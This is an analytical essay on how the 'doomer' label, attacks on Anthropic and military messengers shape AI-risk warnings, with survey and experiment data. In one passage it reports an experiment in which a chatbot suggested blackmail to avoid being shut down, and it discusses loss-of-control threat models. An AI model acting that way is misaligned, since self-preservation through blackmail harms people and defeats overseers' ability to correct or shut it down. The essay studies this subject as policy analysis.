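In the 2000s, members of online forums about oil shortages used "doomer" for people who expected industrial society to collapse. By 2018 it was also the name of an internet cartoon of a despondent young man, and by 2023 it was a common name for people who feared an AI catastrophe.

The word "doomer" still suggests a mood. It describes a researcher's supposed temperament, but not how the researcher reached a conclusion. Critics cannot refute a temperament the way they can attack any of the six premises behind Carlsmith's estimate.

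The word also covers people who agree on very little. Carlsmith first put the risk at about 5 percent, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if it were built. A 5 percent risk might lead someone to ask for more testing, and near-certainty would justify a ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes some campaigners who want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence and others who mainly want people to realize that time may be short. People called doomers also disagree about Anthropic. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira complained that Anthropic, by building AI, makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so. Yet super PACs, political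 groups that can raise unlimited money, call the whole AI safety community doomers and accuse it of promoting rules that favor Anthropic.

About a quarter of the practitioners in the IST survey saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. They would count as doomers if that were the definition. Many more practitioners gave that probability to a loss of control, which they did not necessarily expect to be catastrophic.

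Calling someone a doomer also implies that they would raise an alarm whatever the facts were. A listener can check this by looking for times when that person could have raised one and did not.

### David Sacks's charges against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. On 14 October he replied on X to Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written in an essay that people were growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that they benefit instead. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation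 that was damaging startups.

Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) traces the accusation to a policy dispute. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a major AI law in California.

Sacks made one claim about Anthropic's interests and another about its honesty. The first is plausible because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that might ruin a startup. But the main duties in the California law fall on the biggest developers, so the law is poorly suited to hurting small ones. On the second claim, Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it". Shapira also thought the company's employees were sincere, but he called its mission hypocritical because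 the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Showing that Anthropic gains from its warnings does not show that it made them up, because it could also believe them.

In November Sacks widened the charge, writing that the public distrusted AI because of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase modeled on Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex. In the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traced the $1 billion figure attached to this claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups and concluded that a few donors linked to effective altruism had together given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She named Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and said Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy had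 given by far the most.

Sacks called this "propaganda money" and said it had bought a global publicity campaign. However, Weiss-Blatt's total covers money for studying and reducing the risk, and Open Philanthropy also funds technical research, including at AI companies. Bankman-Fried also could not have been paying for a campaign in 2025, three years after FTX collapsed.

Sacks's evidence that the money had worked was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy that could explain the gap. If donors had manufactured American distrust, Americans would probably worry most about what the donors paid people to discuss. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its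 concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to human relationships. Seismic has a reason to report that the message hasn't reached the public, since it exists to spread it. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same observation to Roytburg, pointing to fears about cheating, bias and jobs.

A publicity campaign does exist. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Sacks's side has money too. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sacks had endorsed a political operation worth more than $100 million to promote the president's AI agenda and punish candidates who favor tougher regulation.

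### Hegseth's attack on Anthropic

The next official attack came from the Pentagon during a contract dispute. Anthropic had supplied the military since June 2024, and its terms banned using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language, and Amodei refused on the 26th.

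On 27 February Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his statement in full. Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism while trying to "strong-arm" the military, and he mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". He said the company's real aim was a veto over military operations.

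Anthropic's dispute with Secretary of War Pete Hegseth was over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not extinction. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company said it supported every lawful national security use of AI except these two. It considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and it considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. A weapons tester could have made the first objection and a civil liberties lawyer the second without believing that AI might escape human control. Hegseth didn't mention extinction either. He used "effective altruism" as a term he evidently expected readers to hear as an insult, although the movement's ideas about AI takeover did not explain the dispute.

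The department's treatment of a competitor suggests that it mattered who was asking. Shortly after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement with the Pentagon that included limits on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that OpenAI claimed to have won everything Anthropic had sought and more. This resembles a messenger effect, in which the same request succeeds or fails depending on who makes it. But the two requests may have been worded differently, the companies had negotiated differently, and OpenAI was describing its own contract. Duffy thought the designation was a power play and quoted an unnamed defense official who had promised, before the deadline, to "make sure they pay a price".

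Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a different reason. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he told CNBC that Claude models "pollute" the supply chain because Anthropic had built a "different policy preference" into them, which could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons. He denied that the measure was a punishment. A buyer may reasonably worry that a supplier's values will affect how a product performs in combat, but that worry is about the product, and tests could settle whether it is justified.

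Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and courts have split over it. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that she found "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 statute on procurement security. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request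 was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

The appeals court's reasoning is nearly the reverse of the extinction-risk argument that people could lose control of an AI system and be unable to stop it. Judge Gregory Katsas was worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

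### The White House and Mythos

Sacks left his post on 26 March 2026. Bose, a Reuters reporter, wrote that Sacks had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of work a year. Sacks became co-chair of the president's science and technology council.

Within weeks an Anthropic model, Mythos, alarmed the White House. It was so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* that a White House briefing helped alarm Vice President Vance. On a call in April he told the heads of the big AI companies that such models could lead to attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were also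 on the call. The White House put its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of the response.

A year earlier, Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was now considering a formal government role in vetting new models. The administration was also working on guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and use Anthropic's models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, joked that the doomer industrial complex included a growing number of federal agencies.

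This overstates the conversion. Vance was worried that people would misuse Mythos to attack banks and hospitals, a concern that doesn't depend on believing AI will escape its operators. Officials could also watch Mythos find flaws, and the National Security Agency was using it to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Michael, who had said that Claude polluted the supply chain, called Mythos a "separate national security moment", as Tangermann reported in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*. He judged the information separately from its source, as the Admiralty Code requires of analysts.

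The new policy followed Sacks's departure, which The Decoder listed as one cause, along with Mythos and growing public concern. But a source told Axios that one testing framework was in the works before Mythos came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Sacks had not changed his general view, though he said that people should take Mythos seriously, according to the Associated Press (2026). On his podcast, *All-In*, he said "I don't think it is" about treating the new models as an existential threat, provided that people used AI to strengthen their defenses.

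Sacks, the main user of the word "doomer", also kept his influence and his access to the president. Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long, according to Basu. The order Trump signed in June still gave national security and cybersecurity officials a much bigger role in examining models before release, and within weeks their alarm led to the withdrawal of an Anthropic model, PBS reported. Calling people "doomers" therefore became less effective once officials could see a danger for themselves.

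### The return of the charge in September

The dispute returned to extinction risk in September 2026. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that after Coxon's warnings about Anthropic spread through Washington, Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". On *All-In*, Sacks and his co-hosts described the alarm as a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Days later, Trump listed the fear of AI as a hoax alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He assured an audience of technology executives by phone that "the robots will not be taking over".

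A claim of conspiracy is harder to answer than a claim of gloominess, because believers can treat every new warning, and any agreement among researchers, as further proof. Coxon's resignation would ordinarily make his warning more credible, since he gave up his job, but the suggestion that someone orchestrated it removes that credibility. Neither Sacks nor Trump had to discuss whether AI systems can be controlled.

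The political result was a compromise on the companies' terms. Anthropic and five other companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration at the event for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, and he was now asking companies to guard against some of it.

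### The case for the label

People who use the word "doomer" have some good reasons for impatience, including a record of false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sacks wrote that Anthropic might be the industry's "boy who cried wolf" and that it would have a serious credibility problem if the threats from Mythos did not materialize.

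Sacks's test is fair in principle, but a few false alarms do not make a source worthless. Suppose a company builds 20 models and warns about four of them. One of those four proves dangerous, and none of the other 16 does. Three of the four warnings were false, yet a warning still raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to 25 percent. The label would fit a company that warned about all 20, but Anthropic has released many models to the public and held back Mythos, whose abilities the government then took seriously. The test is also flawed because a warning can look false when people act on it, as when banks and hospitals repair their software in time to prevent attacks.

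Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against forecasts that run to 2050 or 2070. It is better evidence against anyone who predicted disaster by a date that has passed, and their warnings deserve less weight. This is a reason to track each person's record separately, which people can't do if they label the whole group "doomers."

Critics also object to the proposed remedies. Halting work on superintelligence would mean giving up a possible military advantage, and it is reasonable for a government to demand strong evidence first. But an official can accept the argument about extinction risk and still oppose a halt. Most IST respondents favored testing, which few people would describe as giving up a military advantage.

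In September, Sacks asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). It's a good question, and some of Anthropic's critics in the safety movement ask it too. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals without making anyone much safer, which is why arms control depends on agreements. This only partly excuses the companies, because no competitor forces them to be first.

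Some warnings are also designed to frighten. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of content creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and then it drew 10 million views. The new word came from a detail in Anthropic's research paper, but Spartz chose it for its effect. An analyst who first learned of the experiment from that video would be right to check the paper.

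The most serious charge is that such talk leads to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, industry figures including Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from doomers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who tell the public that a few companies may kill everyone have a duty to reject violence plainly. Whether the companies are creating that danger is a separate question, and as an OpenAI executive, Lehane has a stake in the answer.

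### Whether the word changes professionals' minds

Plenty of evidence shows that powerful people use the word, but most of them are investors, politicians and political groups, and few are career officers or analysts. There is much less evidence that the word changes what those professionals believe, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. IST began its survey more than five months after Sacks's post about the Doomer Industrial Complex and two months after Hegseth's statement, and most respondents still put the chance of losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Without a survey from before the attacks, nobody can tell whether that share had fallen.

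In responding to Mythos, security officials acted on a danger described by a company that their own government had just blacklisted. They could check the claim using the model itself. Nobody can run a comparable check on a claim about human extinction, so listeners have to rely more on the speaker, and a bad reputation may do more harm.

A few insiders have described such harm. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios in June that Anthropic had not done enough to "appreciate the ideological differences" between them (*They screwed us*, 2026). Merve Hickok, who runs a center on AI and digital policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarized the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it. Basu reported that people inside AI companies feared that warnings of catastrophe would come to sound like opposition to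 Trump. These are impressions of a political climate, and none distinguishes the effect of the word "doomer" from the effect of the policy disputes around it.

Changes in behavior can also mislead. Defense contractors began moving away from Anthropic within days of Hegseth's statement, but he had threatened their business with the military. They would have had the same reason to leave even if they thought Anthropic was right.

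## Experiments on military messengers

Experiments like Hovland and Weiss's can separate a speaker's reputation from other pressures. Most experiments with military messengers have been about climate change or war, not AI. They suggest that officers can modestly change some beliefs, mainly about military matters. The readers in these experiments were members of the public.

### Generals on climate change

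For *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) recruited 1,850 Americans in July 2018 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read an appeal for action on climate change that warned either of migration and wars over land and water or of coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. The text attributed the appeal to military leaders, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, climate scientists, or "some groups". The "some groups" attribution is the neutral comparison that Hovland and Weiss lacked. About 185 people read each of the ten versions.

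Naming military leaders as the source made readers more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, whichever appeal they read. The table shows, for each party, how much each source changed that belief on a five-point scale, compared with naming no source.

| Source | Democrats, security appeal | Democrats, environmental appeal | Republicans, security appeal | Republicans, environmental appeal |
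|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military leaders | +0.28 | +0.57 | +0.47 | +0.13 |
| Republican leaders | −0.15 | +0.21 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Democratic leaders | −0.21 | +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| Climate scientists | +0.19 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.09 |

The military leaders had little other effect. In the full sample, attributing the security appeal to them did not change support for renewable energy laws or the belief that climate change is happening, that scientists agree about it, or that it is a hoax. Attributing the environmental appeal to them did not make readers more worried about the environment. Readers apparently trusted officers about the military consequences of climate change but did not defer to them on the science. By analogy, a general might persuade people that AI endangers national security without persuading them that AI systems will escape human control, which is a technical claim.

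On some of those other questions, Republicans responded more to their own party's leaders. The environmental appeal from Republican leaders raised Republican readers' belief in an environmental threat by 0.50 on the five-point scale and their belief in a scientific consensus by 0.60 on a seven-point scale. The same appeal from Democratic leaders made Republicans more inclined to call climate change a hoax, by 0.60.

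Climate scientists did worst with the security appeal. Across the whole sample, people who read the appeal attributed to scientists were less convinced that climate change was happening than people who saw no source. Bolsen and colleagues had made no prediction about this combination. Readers may have thought that scientists who talked about war were speaking outside their field. If so, AI researchers who present extinction as a matter of national security could have the same difficulty, though one unexpected result is weak evidence.

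Many of the differences within each party may be due to chance. The researchers used one-sided tests and marked any result with a p-value below 0.10 in either direction. They marked 24 of 112 comparisons, and chance would produce about 22 if no source had any effect. The finding about military leaders and national security is more believable than most of the others, because the researchers predicted it for the security appeal and the effect is positive in all four columns of the table.

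### A soldier's op-ed

Generals are an elite, and some people suspect them of political ambition. In *A call to arms for climate change*, Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021) tested an ordinary soldier as the messenger instead. In May 2019 they gave 1,702 American adults a short made-up op-ed about climate change. Its stated author was either a climate scientist writing in Scientific American or a soldier with ten years in the Army writing in The Military Times, and it stressed either environmental or national security dangers. A control group read about the history of baseball.

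The main result concerns the most conservative readers. Among them, 16 percent of those who read about baseball accepted that humans cause climate change, compared with 38 percent of those who read the soldier's article on national security. The share who considered climate change very or extremely dangerous rose from 19 to 31 percent. Support for four climate policies, including limits on power plant emissions, did not change.

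These figures combine the effect of the soldier with the effect of reading about climate change at all. Isolating the messenger's effect requires comparing the soldier's version of the article with the scientist's. Motta and colleagues did not report that comparison for the most conservative readers, but it can be estimated roughly from their regression coefficients.

| Article | Humans cause climate change | Climate change is very or extremely dangerous |
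|---|---|---|
| History of baseball | 16 percent | 19 percent |
| Scientist on the environment | 32 percent | 23 percent |
| Soldier on the environment | 31 percent | 19 percent |
| Scientist on national security | 37 percent | 27 percent |
| Soldier on national security | 38 percent | 31 percent |

On national security, the soldier scored about one point higher than the scientist on the first question and four points higher on the second. On the environment, the soldier scored slightly lower. All of these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from the article's content, and the experiment does not support the idea that conservatives need to hear the message from a soldier. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate messenger effect.

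### Generals on the use of force

Whether to go to war is much closer to an officer's expertise. In the summer of 2012, James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver surveyed 5,500 American adults about possible military interventions abroad, telling some of them what senior military leaders thought. According to CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), support for using force fell by 7 percentage points among people told that military leaders opposed it and rose by 3 points among those told that the leaders favored it, with Republicans responding most.

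*Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) reports similar conclusions from a larger series of experiments by the same researchers, with nearly 12,000 completed interviews. Opposition from officers again had more effect than support. The statistical analysis suggested that officers' views mainly affected whether people saw a mission as legitimate and, to a lesser degree, whether they expected it to succeed.

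A general who warns against relying on a powerful AI system is more like an officer who opposes a war than one who endorses it. But participants in these experiments judged whether the country should do something, not whether a danger was real. Someone can oppose a war because generals oppose it, without learning anything new about the enemy.

### Experiments in which the messenger made little difference

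The best recent experiment on AI found almost no messenger effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one, or no text. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward.

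Participants rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The positive text raised the average rating by 20.4 points when a scientist delivered it and by 20.7 when a journalist did. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points with the scientist and 30.4 with the journalist. The messenger mattered for only one of the study's many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators with AI, and that result is probably chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Hafner and others of how households choose their heating, which compared four types of messenger and found that the content of the message made a difference but the messenger did not.

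However, a scientist and a journalist reporting on scientists are fairly similar messengers. Few readers would regard either as an enemy, whereas a retired general and an activist funded by effective altruists might seem to belong to opposing camps. The result is good evidence that a respected messenger adds little to a clear message about AI, but weaker evidence about whether a disliked messenger detracts from it.

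Officers also have little influence on elections. During the 2020 campaign, Golby and Feaver told some respondents that most members of the military, or most retired admirals and generals, supported Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They reported in Good Authority that this did not change the overall vote. But in both 2020 and a 2012 version of the experiment, independents were nearly 10 points more likely to support the Democrat if they heard that the military did. Each group in 2020 had only about 100 independents, too few for that year's result to mean much on its own.

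None of these experiments used a warning about loss of control. Field's test, which showed four texts to AI experts, comes nearest, but the texts differed in content as well as author, so the messenger's effect cannot be isolated. A question in the Reagan Foundation's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) comes close in a different way. When asked only whether more AI in military systems was a good idea, 27 percent of Americans said yes. Just under 40 percent did when the question added that military experts saw a strategic advantage over China. But nearly the same share said yes when the question mentioned human oversight of AI and cited no experts, so the extra information may have mattered more than who provided it.

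### The military's falling reputation

The climate experiments took place when Americans trusted the military more than they do now. The share with a great deal of confidence in it fell from 70 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2026, according to *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026). The *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (Reagan Foundation, 2026) also found that fewer people trusted the military to remain above partisan politics.

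Confidence now depends heavily on party. In late 2025, 67 percent of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in the military, compared with 42 percent of independents and 33 percent of Democrats. One of the survey's pollsters noted in *Americans' Confidence in Military Lowest Since 2018* (2025) that the overall figure barely moved that year because Democrats' confidence fell by more than 10 points while Republicans' rose by about as much. A general's name might therefore add less to a warning today than in 2018, particularly among Democrats.

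Officers can lose credibility by appearing to take sides. In another experiment that Golby and Feaver described in Good Authority, Democrats who read that the military was behaving in a pro-Republican way lowered their ratings of its competence, ethics and honesty by 10 to 16 points. Republicans reacted almost as strongly to pro-Democratic behavior. Officers who warn about AI run the same risk if listeners take the warning as opposition to the president.

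A messenger's influence depends on how partisan the issue is, as well as on the messenger's own politics. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) reports nine survey experiments on issues that included climate change, the rise of China and the use of force. Experts of any kind could change opinions on some issues, but only messages from a named political party worked on the most polarized ones. If loss of control of AI becomes a partisan issue, a Republican official could become more persuasive to Republicans than a general with no party affiliation.

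Evidence also suggests that the military's standing has held up. In 2026 it was still the institution Americans trusted most. Only 19 percent had a great deal of confidence in the technology industry in 2025, so a general would still start with much more public trust than an AI executive. An article in War on the Rocks reports that deference to the military grew in both parties over two decades. In the late 1990s, around 30 percent of Republicans and Democrats strongly agreed that civilians should have the final say on using force. By 2021, only 15 percent of Republicans and 24 percent of Democrats did. However, deference to officers about war does not necessarily extend to their claims about AI.

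### From the public to professionals

National security professionals differ from these samples in ways that could make a general either more or less persuasive to them. Most of the public knows little about individual officers. In surveys from 2019 and 2020, nearly 60 percent of Americans either had never heard of the retired generals Jim Mattis and David Petraeus or didn't know whether they were still serving. To such people, a general represents the military as a whole. A colonel or a Pentagon official may have worked for the general, remember a bad decision he made, or know which defense companies now pay him.

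Professionals can also judge which topics a general is qualified to discuss. An officer who has commanded an armored division knows how units behave under pressure, but not whether a language model will resist correction. Listeners who understand this may give more weight to an engineer on AI, even one with unpopular associates. The general would be a better authority on whether commanders will hand over too much to AI systems, or whether the military tests those systems properly.

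On the other hand, a general is a fellow officer. Republicans in the climate experiment responded to Republican leaders partly, it seems, because these leaders belonged to their group and were saying something unexpected. Officers might respond to a senior officer for the same reasons. But officers who depend on a superior for promotion may express agreement that they don't feel.

Prior knowledge probably reduces the effect of any messenger. Democrats in the climate experiment already gave answers near the top of several scales, so no source could raise them much. Many of the practitioners in the IST survey work on AI and have presumably heard the arguments more than once. A single paragraph from a new messenger would affect them less than it would affect someone new to the subject. Members of the public also answered right after reading the message, before anyone could contradict it, whereas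 officials usually hear opposing arguments.

### The sample problem

Testing professionals directly is difficult because there are few of them and they are busy. IST offered $150 each and still got only 111 responses. Suppose researchers had divided those people into two groups, of 55 and 56, and shown each group the same warning under a different name. The smallest difference they could reliably detect is about

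2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

where n is the number of people in each group and the answer is in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's opinions vary. The 2.8 comes from two common conventions. Researchers accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that does not exist, and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that does.

| People per group | Smallest detectable difference | Equivalent change from 50 percent agreement |
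|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.53 standard deviations | 27 percentage points |
| 175 | 0.30 standard deviations | 15 percentage points |
| 800 | 0.14 standard deviations | 7 percentage points |

The military leaders' four effects in the climate experiment average roughly 0.3 standard deviations. A study the size of IST's would probably miss an effect that large, so a null result would be very weak evidence that no effect exists. If the study did find an effect, it would probably overestimate it. With 55 people per group, an estimate would have to be about 0.37 or more to be statistically significant, even if the true effect were only 0.2. Detecting a change as small as the 7-point drop in support for war caused by officers' opposition would take about 1,600 professionals.

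Other researchers have shown that officials will take part in experiments. *Public opinion and decisions about military force in democracies* describes one in which members of the Israeli parliament were given an imaginary crisis and randomly varied information about what the public wanted. In *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) noted that most research of this kind overlooks the unelected officials who advise on the use of force. These advisers' reactions to AI warnings are also the least known.

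### A direct test

A useful experiment would need at least three groups of about 175 professionals each, all reading the same one-page warning about loss of control. The first group would see no name on the page, the second would see a retired general's name, and the third would see an AI researcher's name and be told that effective altruists fund the researcher's employer. Compared with the unsigned page, less persuasion under the researcher's name would be a credibility discount, and more under the general's name would be a bonus for rank. A fourth group could see the researcher's name without the funding, to separate distrust of the donors from distrust of AI researchers in general.

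This audience would quickly spot an invented general. The researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by using a statement signed by both a real general and a real AI researcher, and showing each reader only one signature.

Three groups would require 525 people. IST received about one completed survey for every three invitations, so at that rate researchers would need to send roughly 1,650 invitations. Paying each participant $150 would cost about $79,000. Asking participants for their views a week or two beforehand would reduce the number needed, because researchers could then measure how much each person's views changed. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 90 people per group would be enough. However, some people might stick to their first answer to appear consistent.

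Researchers should ask separately about loss of control, catastrophe and extinction, since a general might change participants' opinions on loss of control but not on extinction. They should also ask whether participants would include the warning in a briefing for their boss, to show whether fear of ridicule keeps believers quiet. The sample should include people who work on AI and people who do not. Researchers should repeat the questions four weeks later, as Hovland and Weiss did, to check for a sleeper effect.

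## Officers, intelligence officials and diplomats who have warned about AI

Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence about real messengers comes from individual cases. Several former officers, diplomats and security officials have warned about AI in public, and audiences listened closely to some of them. But they chose what to say, whom to address and when to speak, so their former rank is only one possible reason for the response.

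### Jack Shanahan

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which worked to bring AI to every branch of the armed forces. That background makes him hard to dismiss as an enemy of military AI. In September 2026 he and Philip Reiner, the chief executive of IST, wrote the foreword to the survey report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, and called its results "not comforting". They compared the report's central question to the one the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the probability that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and then decide whether the project should go ahead.

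Shanahan and Reiner wanted independent capacity to test AI systems, inside and outside government, rather than a halt. The Pentagon had learned from its early projects that algorithms fail where data is poor, where testing falls short and where the stakes are highest. They also told AI companies that experts cannot agree on whether people would notice a loss of control before it mattered. Shanahan can speak about testing from experience, but he has no special authority on the survey's figures. He and Reiner wrongly attributed its finding about unacceptable risk to more than 100 experts, when it was based on answers from only 56.

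A year earlier, Shanahan had endorsed a far more alarming work, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a comment on the book's website. He wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but allowed that this might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". He praised the book's proposals on global guardrails, which he thought deserved serious consideration.

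Shanahan's two statements are consistent, because he takes loss of control seriously but doubts that it will end in extinction. The typical survey respondent held the same view. Nothing in the foreword suggests that he had changed his mind about extinction by 2026, so advocates would misrepresent him by citing him as a general who believes the whole argument. His other warnings are about what people should let machines decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argued that only human leaders should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he wrote that it was "ludicrous" to suggest putting any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Marcus in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

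Shanahan resembles the reticent official in the earlier illustration. He helped build military AI, so he has little reason to exaggerate its dangers, and his stated doubts show that he does not accept every warning. Several people in Washington were surprised that he endorsed the book at all, according to *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. His view should therefore count for a good deal on loss of control, though on extinction it counts mildly against the argument.

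### Other former officials who endorsed the book

Five more people with security backgrounds praised the book. Some of their comments are on the book's website, and Yudkowsky and Soares quote the others in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

| Endorser | Former post | Position on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal | Senior director, National Security Council | Finds the case that it would almost certainly happen compelling |
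| Fiona Hill | Senior director, National Security Council | Describes the authors' case and calls the book serious |
| Emma Sky | Political adviser to the US commander in Iraq | Describes the authors' case and calls them credible |
| R.P. Eddy | Director, National Security Council | Does not mention it, but demands guardrails |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Under secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Tells readers they need not agree with the prediction |

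A count of titles would put six security professionals, including Shanahan, behind the book about extinction, but only Wolfsthal plainly accepts its conclusion. He was President Obama's senior adviser on nuclear security and has spent much of his career thinking about weapons that could destroy a civilization. That experience may make him a better judge of such dangers, or more inclined to see them. Hill and Sky recommend the book warmly but attribute the forecast to the book rather than endorsing it themselves.

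### Susan Rice and Mike Mullen

Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama. Both signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence in October 2025. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* lists both as signatories, and Fortune (2025) lists Mullen.

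The statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence, at least for now, which is a much stronger demand than Shanahan's call for testing. However, its preamble lists many concerns, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and "potential human extinction", so a signature does not show which of these persuaded the signer.

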